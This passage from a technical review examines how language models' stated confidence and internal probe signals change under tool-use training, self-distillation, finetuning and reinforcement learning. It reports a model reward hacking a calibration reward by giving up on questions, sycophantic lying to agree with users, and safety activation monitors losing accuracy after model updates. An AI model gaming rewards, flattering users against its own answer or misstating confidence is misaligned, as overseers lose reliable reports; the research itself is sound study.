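W contains only questions the model got wrong in all three settings, so a change in which questions it fails can't affect the result. Each cell below gives the values without a tool, with a prompted tool and after tool-use training.

| Questions | Tool | Accuracy (%) | Confidence on shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 15.5 / 34.3 / 43.1 | 0.879 / 0.901 / 0.948 |
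| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7 / 22.4 / 27.4 | 0.859 / 0.911 / 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2 / 4.4 / 18.2 | 0.968 / 0.915 / 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7 / 5.8 / 19.8 | 0.968 / 0.904 / 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4 / 48.6 / 77.0 | 0.971 / 0.913 / 0.890 |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, and code lowered it. Both differences between the model without tools and the trained version were statistically significant.

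Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback. Faulty code often produces a syntax error or an exception, a clear sign that something is wrong, but a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The model may then treat the presence of text as support for its answer, especially when a passage shares words with the question. They also suggest that searching itself serves as a form of due diligence, which raises the model's confidence regardless of the results. They didn't test this explanation, but one could replace the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones and see whether confidence still rises.

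The pilot can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the task, because it always paired search with factual questions and code with mathematics. Confidence on the mathematics problems also started at about 0.97, so it had little room to rise. The prompted code setting reduced accuracy on all three sets, so this small model was using the interpreter badly and may have seen many error messages. A better comparison would offer both tools on the same questions.

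Between a third and three-quarters of each change in confidence had already appeared in the prompted setting, before any training, so access to the tool was enough to produce that share. A researcher who calibrates a model without tools, trains it to search and then tests it with search would therefore mix the effect of tool access with the effect of training. Testing the trained model with the tool switched off as well would help to separate them.

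The search-trained model's accuracy rose by much more than its confidence, so it could also be more confident on the shared errors and still be less overconfident overall. Its ECE on NQ was 0.528. The original model got only 15.5% of the questions right, so if its confidence on all questions was close to its 0.879 on the shared errors, the gap between its confidence and accuracy was about 0.72.

### A calibration reward for tool use

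Xuan and colleagues then added stated confidence to the reward for search training. One version gives the calibration term of the RLCR reward an adjustable weight λ, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

R = z − λ(c − z)²

RLCR itself has λ = 1. At that setting, a right answer with zero confidence and a wrong answer with zero confidence both earn 0. An honest attempt at a question with a 20% chance of success earns only 0.04 on average, so the model gains little by trying. Their own design, the margin-separated calibration reward, keeps the two outcomes apart:

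R = z · [1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²)] − (1 − z) · β₂c²

Every right answer now earns at least 1, and every wrong answer earns at most 0. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on NQ and on SimpleQA-verified, a factual question set outside the training data.

| Reward | NQ accuracy | NQ ECE | NQ AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
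| Brier term, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Brier term, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

With λ = 1, the model looks almost perfectly calibrated but answers half as many NQ questions correctly. Xuan and colleagues regard this as reward hacking. The model seems to give up on many questions and assign those answers no confidence, which makes its errors easy to rank.

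The margin-separated reward is less new than it looks. If β₁ and β₂ have the same value β, it simplifies to

R = (1 + β) · [z − (β / (1 + β)) · (c − z)²]

This is the weighted Brier reward with λ = β/(1 + β), times a constant that GRPO removes when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The improvement over RLCR then comes from giving calibration less weight, which is consistent with the similar results for λ = 1/3. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the reward is no longer proper, and the confidence that maximizes expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right becomes pβ₁ / (pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂).

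The scores also suggest that these reports are coarse. For the model trained with λ = 1, ECE equals the Brier score on all three question sets, as it does when a model writes only 0 or 100. The two scores are almost equal for the margin-separated reward too. Such a model can separate likely errors from likely successes, but its reports give little information about degrees of doubt.

In the code setting, the same reward reduced ECE on AIME 2024 from 0.692 to 0.573 and raised AUROC from 0.489 to 0.548, still close to chance. Deterministic feedback made the model less confident in its errors, but its reports remained unreliable on hard problems.

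### A teacher that has seen the solution

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang et al.) studies on-policy distillation in which one model is both student and teacher. The student is given only the question x, while the teacher is also given extra information z, such as the solution. In self-distillation finetuning (SDFT), z is a demonstration from the dataset. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), z is a successful attempt by the model.

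The student writes a response y, which ends with its confidence. Student and teacher then each assign probabilities to every token, and training reduces the sum of the differences between them:

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, z, y₍<t₎) )

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and y₍<t₎ is the response before token t. The sum includes the confidence tokens, so the student learns the teacher's confidence along with its reasoning.

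Suppose the student solves a problem in three of eight attempts, while the teacher, with the solution in view, solves it almost every time. A confidence of 1.0 is reasonable for the teacher. The student has to answer without the solution, and its own record supports only 0.375. Zhang and colleagues formalize this with μ(x), the student's chance of success, and μ_T(x, z), the chance of success given the extra information. If the information helps on average, then

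E[μ_T(x, z) − μ(x)] > 0

The student can't recover μ_T from the question alone. If the extra information were not selected for success, the student's best estimate under squared error would be μ(x).

They also argue that the teacher makes the student's responses less varied. If a is the reasoning and answer, H its entropy and I the information that z provides about it, then

H(a | x, z) = H(a | x) − I(a; z | x)

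Seeing the solution removes some of the uncertainty about what to write, and training pulls the student toward the narrower distribution.

The inequality for μ_T follows almost directly from the assumption that z helps. It also describes the teacher's chance of success when it writes the answer itself, but during training the teacher scores an answer the student wrote. A teacher that compared a wrong answer with the solution could give it low confidence. Mean confidence rose in the experiments, so the teacher evidently didn't do so often enough to prevent this.

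A simpler explanation is that the teacher copies the line "Confidence: 1.0", which ends the demonstration in its SDFT prompt. Zhang and colleagues report no run without that line, so we can't tell from their results how much of the certainty comes from seeing a solution and how much from seeing the number.

Even a teacher that checked every answer perfectly would be a poor source of confidence under this loss. Take a group of answers that look alike to the student, of which a share p is right, and treat the confidence as one token. The student's best distribution is

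π(c) ∝ exp( E[log π_T(c)] )

If the teacher puts 99% of its probability on "1.0" for right answers and 99% on "0.0" for wrong ones, the student's odds of writing "1.0" rather than "0.0" are 99²ᵖ⁻¹, where p is the probability that its answer is right. With p = 0.7, the student writes "1.0" about 86% of the time and "0.0" otherwise, and never learns to write "0.7".

### The student's own success rate as the target

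The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), keeps the teacher's guidance on reasoning and replaces its confidence. For each question the student makes K attempts, and an automatic check gives Rₖ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The target is the share that succeed:

μ̂(x) = (1 / K) · Σₖ Rₖ

This number replaces the confidence stated in both the student's response and the teacher's prompt, and the usual loss is then applied. In the example above, both would contain 0.375. New attempts are generated during training, so the target is updated as the student's accuracy improves. This adds almost no computation to SDPO, which already generates several attempts per question.

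The model was best calibrated when K was 8 or higher and overconfident when K was from 1 to 4. Zhang and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to coarse targets, which can only be 0 or 1 when K is 1. But ConfTuner learned intermediate confidences from one sampled answer per question. Its loss is a proper scoring rule, whereas matching a teacher that assigns full confidence to either 0 or 1 pushes the student toward the extremes, as the calculation above shows.

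In the tool-use tests, the model has to choose a function and fill in its parameters. One test asked for the text of Proverbs 18:24, and both the SDFT and CaOPD models added optional parameters that the reference answer leaves out. The SDFT model stated a confidence of 1.00, and the CaOPD model stated 0.10.

The next table gives mean confidence, followed by the overconfidence gap in percentage points. The CaOPD row uses SDFT as its base method.

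| Training | Qwen3-8B, chemistry | Qwen3-8B, tool use | Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | Olmo 3 7B, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.897 (+58.7) | 0.971 (+32.4) | 0.831 (+49.3) | 0.911 (+36.7) |
| SDFT | 0.972 (+48.1) | 0.996 (+32.0) | 0.882 (+43.0) | 0.981 (+30.5) |
| SDPO | 0.935 (+12.9) | 0.973 (+31.1) | 0.949 (+31.9) | 0.985 (+30.5) |
| CaOPD | 0.382 (−11.8) | 0.699 (−0.7) | 0.529 (+8.1) | 0.891 (+17.0) |

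CaOPD reduced the gap in every column, although it made Qwen underconfident on chemistry. Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary distillation or rose slightly.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ordinary distillation raised mean confidence in all eight comparisons with the original models, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight. For Qwen on chemistry, SDFT raised accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%, and the gap fell from 58.7 points to 48.1. They also write that ordinary distillation systematically worsens overconfidence and widens the gap, but their results show only the rise in confidence, not a wider gap.

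The discrimination results don't fit the claim well either. Strict pairwise ranking (SPR), which gives no credit for ties, improved in six of the eight comparisons. The clearest exception was Qwen on tool use, where SDFT reduced SPR from 0.396 to 0.085. Ordinary distillation can severely weaken a model's ranking of its own answers, but it doesn't do so reliably.

They extend the argument to commercial models, which they say remain overconfident however capable they become. Most of the 12 models they tested on chemistry were overconfident, but Claude Opus 4.6's mean confidence matched its accuracy, at 83.8%, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. The developers don't publish their full training recipes, so we can't tell from the scores what part distillation played.

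### The sequential test

Zhang and colleagues call it "calibration forgetting" when a model loses calibration as it learns one task after another. They trained Qwen3-8B on tool use, then on chemistry, and tested it on chemistry. One run used SDFT in both stages and the other used CaOPD in both.

| Tool-use stage | Chemistry stage | ECE on chemistry | SPR on chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDFT | SDFT | 0.513 | 0.230 |
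| CaOPD | CaOPD | 0.126 | 0.662 |
| CaOPD | SDFT | not run | not run |
| SDFT | CaOPD | not run | not run |

The two completed runs differ greatly, but the difference doesn't show whether calibration survives later training, because CaOPD supplied a confidence target in the chemistry stage too. The last row of the table would test whether that stage alone is enough. The row above it, with calibration first and ordinary training afterward, would be the decisive test of survival.

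The SDFT run also had little calibration to lose. A model trained with SDFT on chemistry alone had an ECE of 0.486, compared with 0.513 after both stages. Mean confidence barely changed, from 0.972 to 0.968, and ECE rose by about as much as accuracy fell. The fall in SPR, from 0.387 to 0.230, is better evidence that the earlier stage did harm.

Zhang and colleagues also report a "complete" collapse, in which SPR fell to 0.000 when the model was trained in the opposite order, chemistry first and then tool use, and tested on tool use. But SPR was already down to 0.085 after SDFT on tool use alone. Every accuracy reported for this test set in the experiment is a multiple of 1/68, which suggests it has only 68 requests. At that size, a score of 0.085 could come from just two wrong answers with reduced confidence, so the further fall to zero may mean very little.

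In both orders, the researchers tested the model only on the task it learned last. To measure forgetting, they would also have to test it on the first task after the second round of training and see whether it had kept the calibration it learned there.

The paper tested whether training on one task changes confidence on another. After CaOPD on chemistry alone, Qwen's mean confidence on tool use was 0.954, close to the original 0.971, and its SPR was 0.332, below the original 0.396. After CaOPD on tool use, ECE on chemistry was 0.358, compared with 0.599 after SDFT, but SPR was about the same (0.348 and 0.353). The paper calls what the model learned a "meta-skill", but in Qwen the ability to rank answers mostly did not transfer between tasks.

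If the missing run followed CaOPD with SDFT, it would test whether calibrated reports withstand training toward certainty, because SDFT's teacher prompt contains a confidence of 1.0 and its loss covers the confidence tokens. To test whether the reports survive training that doesn't target confidence, a researcher would have to remove the confidence line from the second stage or exclude its tokens from the loss.

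### Finetuning on a new domain

Ordinary supervised finetuning on a new domain usually contains no confidence reports, so it is the closest match to the neutral case. It is also the least studied. The clearest measurement of stated confidence is in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, where finetuning generally worsened the Brier score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

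*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers many more conditions but measures token probabilities and agreement among samples. It tests 12 such scores on six models and three tasks (translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics), which makes 216 combinations. The measure is the prediction-rejection ratio:

PRR = (AUC_conf − AUC_random) / (AUC_oracle − AUC_random)

To compute PRR, one discards answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and records the average quality of the rest. AUC is the area under the resulting curve. A PRR of 1 matches an oracle that discards the worst answers first, and a PRR of 0 matches discarding at random.

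After finetuning, PRR was worse in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 of them statistically significant). The paper concludes that finetuning changes these scores substantially and in a direction that the original model doesn't predict.

The even split arises partly because some of the 12 scores, such as entropy, are high when a model is uncertain, and the study appears not to have reversed their signs. For the BART model on reading comprehension, PRR rose by 0.626 for average token probability and fell by 0.638 for average token entropy. Both scores are calculated from the same probabilities, so the two changes probably reflect the same improvement with opposite signs.

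Average token probability, which has an unambiguous direction, improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the five declines were in the four smaller models on school mathematics. The direction of the change therefore looks more predictable than it does from the headline figures. The paper acknowledges that some of the improvement may only reflect that the original models weren't yet attempting the task properly. When it compares the first epoch of finetuning with the last instead, 110 combinations get worse, but only two of those declines are significant.

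In the same study, the token probabilities of individual answers tended to rise from epoch to epoch whether or not the answers improved. On reading comprehension, 51% of Llama 3.1 8B's test answers gained confidence while losing quality between the first epoch and the end of finetuning. Confidence was also slightly higher on questions that resembled the training data. A stated confidence linked to token probability would shift in the same way, even if the link remained intact. Shihab and colleagues also found that the reliability of uncertainty estimates can fall earlier and more sharply than accuracy.

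*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) studies a related kind of self-report, whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. Finetuning on HotpotQA made models less likely to admit this, but information about what they knew could still be read from their hidden states, and a little honesty training restored the behaviour. Admitting ignorance is a cruder report than giving a probability, but these results are what one would expect if finetuning had damaged the models' ability to report what they know rather than the internal information behind those reports.

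### Does the training method matter?

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, compared supervised finetuning with RLVR on mathematics and code. They tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 15 measures of behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness, sycophancy and acceptance of correction. Supervised finetuning moved the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average and RLVR by 1.53. Using a statistical test with a five-point margin, they found shifts in 18 of the 60 combinations of model and measure after supervised finetuning, and in three after RLVR.

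None of the 15 aspects is calibration or stated confidence, so the low average change under RLVR does not show that it would also do less damage to a trained link between stated confidence and correctness. Ma and colleagues found that GRPO brought Qwen3-8B's stated confidence close to chance as a guide to correctness. A low average can also hide a large change in one behaviour, such as the large shift in hallucination rate that RLVR produced in Llama 3.1 8B.

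The comparison also favours RLVR in ways unrelated to its reward. On mathematics, supervised finetuning used four times the learning rate of RLVR and more than twice as many steps. RLVR had a penalty for moving away from the original model. When Elcock and colleagues added such a penalty to supervised finetuning in two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average drift from 4.68 points to 2.29. Limiting how far the weights can move may therefore matter as much as the choice between examples and rewards.

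### The missing experiment

No published study appears to test this directly by training a model to report its confidence and then training it further without any confidence target. Zhang and colleagues train in two stages, but they calibrate in both or in neither. Xuan and colleagues train confidence and tool use together. The domain finetuning studies start from models that were not trained to report their confidence.

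The CalibSFT experiments of Wang and colleagues come closest, and they include RLVR on answers alone as a baseline. One of their five confidence-training methods, Rewarding Doubt, starts from a model already trained by RLVR and then tunes only its confidence. If CalibSFT came before both steps, the model after RLVR but before confidence tuning would have learned calibrated reports and then trained on correctness alone. Wang and colleagues report gains for models after the final confidence training, not for this intermediate model. Testing it on the same questions as the CalibSFT checkpoint would supply the missing result for RLVR with little extra work.

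## Does the internal signal survive when the stated number does not?

No study has run the direct experiment on trained confidence reports, but researchers have tested probes before and after later training, and some also recorded the model's answers. Most of these probes detect something other than confidence, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. They still help to show whether post-training erases information from the hidden states or changes how the model turns that information into an answer. The information usually survives better than the answers do, though often in a form that a probe trained beforehand reads poorly.

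### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers fit a frozen probe on one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to later ones. They train a refitted probe separately on each checkpoint's hidden states. Comparing the two probes helps explain what later training has done to the model.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The hidden states encode the information much as before |
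| Fails | Works | The information is there, but the hidden states encode it differently |
| Fails | Fails | The information is weaker, or this kind of probe can no longer read it |

A correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer is right, and later training changes the answers. A frozen probe then has to work with both new hidden states and a new mix of right and wrong answers. A refitted probe learns from fresh correctness labels, which gives it an advantage over both the frozen probe and the stated number. Refitting also keeps the probe's average score in line with the model's accuracy, so stated numbers that are merely out of date will look worse than the probe's scores, even if they rank the answers just as well.

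### Moving a probe from a base model to its successors

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested probes that judge whether a statement in the prompt is true. They computed a truth direction t from the hidden states h of the base model:

t = mean h over true statements − mean h over false statements

The probe classifies a new statement by computing σ(hᵀt). Du and colleagues built it from five sets of statements, on subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested it on a sixth. They then applied the base model's direction to post-trained versions of the model. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six possible test sets.

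| Post-trained model | Refitted probe | Frozen probe from the base model | Largest loss on one test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 90.6% | 91.3% | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.7% | 93.2% | 2.3 points |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 87.2% | 89.0% | 0.2 points |

The frozen probe did slightly better on average, which is possible because neither probe had trained on the test set. Steering with the base model's direction also flipped the post-trained models' "true" and "false" answers about as well as steering with their own directions.

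The refusal direction transferred less well. When Du and colleagues removed the instruction-tuned Llama model's own refusal direction, it refused 1% of harmful requests instead of 98%. Removing the base model's refusal direction instead lowered the rate only to 95%. They also tested whether "entropy neurons", which make token probabilities more or less concentrated without changing which token ranks first, explain why post-trained models differ in confidence from base models. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, so these couldn't explain the difference.

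Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured how far a probe's direction moves as well as whether the probe still works. The probes detect harmful requests, not confidence. Tsatsos trained them on four base models with prompts from XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in "kill a Python process". Each base model had two later versions, one instruction-tuned and one finetuned on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1.

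The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the frozen probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. To see why such a large rotation can do so little harm, one can convert AUROC into the distance between the two classes, measured in units of their spread:

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

If the classes form two equal round clouds, rotating the direction by an angle θ multiplies the distance between them, d′, by cos θ. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. A rotation of 30° leaves 87% of that, or 1.81, for an AUROC of 0.90. In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probe ignores.

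Decision thresholds were less reliable. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, even in the base models. That failure came from changing the dataset, but changing the model also shifted the scores. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A frozen confidence probe could likewise preserve its ranking while giving the wrong probabilities.

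Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because their hidden states had barely moved from the base model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 for each prompt. This suggests that frozen probes could stay accurate under RLVR, but the comparison used hidden states on given prompts. A confidence probe reads hidden states on the model's own answers, and these states can change even when the states on a fixed text don't.

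### When frozen probes stop working

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much larger losses. The study tested four kinds of safety probe on two models before and after 12 routine updates, and counted how often AUROC fell by at least 0.05. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, caused such a drop in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the type. Finetuning with low-rank adapters caused one in 43% of cases, and finetuning an already quantized model in 54%. Probes refitted to the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so finetuning had mostly moved the information rather than erased it.

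How often a probe failed also depended on what it detected. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information and in 8% for probes related to refusal. The stability of a truth probe is therefore weak evidence that a confidence probe would also be stable.

These studies' results may differ partly because their probes read the hidden states at different positions. Du and colleagues used the last token of the statement, and Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of a plain prompt. Duan's probes read the final token of a prompt in chat format, after the user's text and just before the model's response. Probes on the response itself lost as much or more. If post-training mainly changes the states from which a model answers, frozen probes at those positions should fail first.

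### Represented but misread

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared both positions in the same models. Six open base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions had to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. For each text, Laubrock took the difference between the log probabilities of the two possible answers, then measured how well this difference separated the two kinds of text as an AUROC and converted that to d′. A d′ of 0 means chance, and a negative d′ means that the model tends to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

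Probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. The models' answers were mostly near chance. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version.

The results varied a lot around the average. Two of the six model families hardly changed, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompt wordings Laubrock tried. In most cases, the model gave the same one-word answer to nearly every text, before and after post-training. The decline was therefore largely in the token probabilities, and someone reading only the answers would often have seen no difference.

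At the positions of the text itself, moving a probe between the base and post-trained model lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. Many of these probes had the maximum score, which can hide a loss, but the largest loss was only 0.16 on the chat messages, where scores were below the maximum. At the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the average loss in the top third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9. Refitted probes still worked there, though in four of the six families they did worse than in the base model on at least one type of text. Post-training had mostly changed how the information was encoded at that position, but some of it had become harder to read even with a new probe.

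The comparison with confidence is limited because simple classifiers based on word frequencies separated the texts as well as the probes did, so the information was already in the prompt. To judge confidence, a model has to estimate whether its own answer is likely to be right, and later training could damage that computation more easily than it could hide information in a text.

### Which layers and positions carry the change

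Laubrock used two interventions to find where post-training had changed the judgment. Model stitching joins the first layers of one checkpoint to the remaining layers of another. The two parts fit together because both checkpoints come from the same pretrained weights. These are the results for Apertus 1.5 8B, a 32-layer model, on the textbook summaries.

| First 8 layers | Other 24 layers | d′ of the answers |
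|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 |
| Base | SFT | 0.59 |
| SFT | Base | −0.50 |

The first eight layers determined whether the answers were informative. In Apertus, putting the base model's late layers back on top of the finetuned early ones made the judgment worse. The work on where models compute confidence suggested restoring the late layers after later training to see whether the stated number recovers. If a confidence link behaved like the judgment in Apertus, that test would miss damage that begins in earlier layers.

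Stitching can introduce effects of its own, since both combinations fell outside the range of the two original models. The result also held only partly on the chat messages, where the base model's first eight layers undid the effect of finetuning but the finetuned model's first eight layers didn't produce it.

Laubrock's other intervention, activation patching, copied hidden states from one checkpoint into the same layer and positions of the other. At layer 16, giving the finetuned Apertus model the base model's states for the text left its answers near chance, with a d′ of −0.11. Giving it the base model's states for the question and answer label that follow the text raised d′ to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43. The reverse swap lowered the base model's d′ to −0.42. OLMo 2 7B showed the same pattern at this layer.

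In the lower layers, the states of the text also carried part of the change in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2. By the middle layers, the change was in how later positions used the information they had taken from the text. In a confidence report, those later positions would be the request for a confidence level and the label just before the number.

### The opposite result for negated statements

Post-training can also make a model's answers reflect its internal signal better. Laubrock asked the same models whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. Refitted probes at the last position separated true from false statements perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. The table gives d′ for the models' answers. The maximum possible d′ on this test is 4.54.

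| Model | Base | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The Gemma base models put less than a third of their probability on the words "True" and "False", so their scores are less certain. But Apertus went from ranking the statements mostly the wrong way round to ranking them perfectly, and its probe score was the maximum both times.

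Stitching located this repair mainly in layers 9 to 16, later than the change in the authorship judgments. At layer 16, inserting the finetuned model's states from after the statement into the base model fully repaired the answers in both Apertus and OLMo 2. But in OLMo 2, the states of the statement itself accounted for 82% of the repair at layer 12. Finetuning had changed both how this model represented a negated statement and how it read that representation. A probe can score perfectly before and after such a change, because it only needs the two classes to remain separable.

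The training data may explain why the two judgments moved in opposite directions. OLMo 2's finetuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock found none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test this, Laubrock finetuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 authorship judgments on news articles.

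Training on the ordinary conversations alone left the authorship answers close to those of the base model. When correctly labelled judgments were added, d′ reached 2.18 on the newspaper segments, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random. On the chat messages, the correct labels lowered d′ to −0.58, because the features that indicate AI writing in news articles indicate human writing in chats. Probes at the text positions barely changed in any of these runs.

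A small number of examples was therefore enough to redirect the readout while the representation of the text stayed almost the same. This suggests that a few thousand later examples with misleading confidence reports could damage a model's trained confidence reports more than many examples with none. The evidence on neutral training is weaker, because the model could barely judge authorship before the ordinary conversations, so there was little ability to lose, and because that run used low-rank adapters. OLMo 2's official finetuning, which updated all the weights on about 940,000 conversations, lowered d′ to about −0.5 on both the newspaper segments and the summaries.

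### Reinforcement learning and information the model doesn't use

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tracked a different kind of information during reinforcement learning. Their prompts assign a task to each of several names, add distracting tokens and end with a question about which task belongs to one of the names. They tested whether a probe could read the correct task from the hidden state at the end of the question.

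They applied this test to checkpoints from Olmo 3 7B's reinforcement learning on code. With ten pairs in the prompt, the share of right answers fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 training steps, while they detected no trend in the accuracy of a refitted probe. This suggests that the output got worse while the information behind it survived, but the evidence is thin. With 300 trials per checkpoint, the fall is only about two standard errors. With five checkpoints, a rank test could detect a trend only if the probe's accuracy moved in the same direction from each checkpoint to the next.

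In another analysis of reinforcement learning with a coding reward, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for the frozen probe and to 0.792 for the refitted one. Refitting therefore recovered only about half of the loss. They caution that these figures don't divide the change neatly into information that moved and information that disappeared.

Supervised finetuning had the opposite effect in OLMo 2 7B. The model made 58 errors in 400 trials of the task, down from 194, and probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. As with the negated statements, this result shows that later training can make a model's information easier to use.

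Ravulapalli and Chadha also warn against treating information that a probe can read as information that the model uses or has failed to pass on. They give a small counterexample. Let Z be the right answer, either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the final hidden state R be equal to Z. Suppose the model's scores for the two answers are

S = (0, Z − 2)

The second score is −2 or −1, so the model always chooses the first answer and is wrong half the time. A probe on R gives the right answer in every one of these cases. The second score also reveals Z exactly, so the scores still contain all the information, and it is lost only when the model chooses the highest one. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model lost the information before it computed the scores.

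Saturated confidence can hide information in the same way. In the earlier example of a reward that favours high numbers, the probabilities of the confidence tokens still depended on whether the answer was right. Researchers should therefore compare the probe with those probabilities, as well as with the stated number, before concluding that the link between the signal and the report has broken.

Ravulapalli and Chadha ran a similar comparison on their own task with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. Among the final checkpoint's errors, a classifier trained on the hidden state did no better than one trained on the answer scores. The test had only 193 errors and 20 training examples for each possible answer, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

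### Probes and stated confidence in the same model

Few studies compare a correctness probe with stated confidence in a model that has had further training. Xi and colleagues found that, in the reasoning models they studied, a probe applied just before the final answer was well calibrated, while stated confidence was too high. Zhao and colleagues found a circuit that inflates stated confidence. It responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is right, so the hidden states could still contain information about correctness that has little effect on the stated number.

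Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with stated confidence in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with an RLVR-based method to predict real events. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right about 70% of the time. But the two had almost equal AUROCs, so stated confidence ranked the forecasts nearly as well as the probe did.

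The stated numbers rank the model's answers almost as well as the probe does, so the main problem seems to be that their values don't match the model's accuracy. The probe was trained on examples labelled with the actual outcomes, which helps it match that accuracy. A fairer comparison would use the same labels to convert each stated number into an observed accuracy, and much of the probe's advantage might then disappear. The figures also describe only the finished model, so they don't show whether the forecasting training made its stated confidence better or worse.

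The same study found evidence that these probes track what drives a forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed influential news articles from the prompt and measured how much the forecast, the written reasoning and the probe's output changed. Changes in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the forecast, compared with 0.22 for changes in the reasoning. In 23% of the cases where an article had a large influence, the forecast changed without a corresponding change in the reasoning.

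Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found that neither probes nor stated confidence predicted wrong final answers on arithmetic problems with a corrupted step. They gave models multi-step problems and replaced the result of one earlier step with a wrong value. Probes detected the corrupted step with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants, but were near chance at predicting whether the corruption would lead to a wrong final answer. When asked for their confidence, the models gave reports that collapsed to two values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both.

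The study's design partly explains this result. The probes had learned to detect a corrupted step, and every example in the second comparison contained one, so there was little left for them to distinguish. A probe trained to predict wrong final answers might have done better. The models also had no further training during the study, so it didn't test whether the signal survives later training. It does show that a probe can score almost perfectly on one target while giving no useful warning about another, so an error detector that survives later training may not work as a confidence signal.

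### When post-training reshapes the signal

Some post-training changes how different kinds of truth relate to each other inside a model. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* using sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They asked models science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a short biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They collected the cases in which the model switched to that answer.

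Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected these lies moderately well in base models, with an AUROC of 0.74 for both Llama 70B and Llama 8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B. The directions for sycophantic lying and for other kinds of falsehood were also less similar in the chat models. Qwen models showed similar results.

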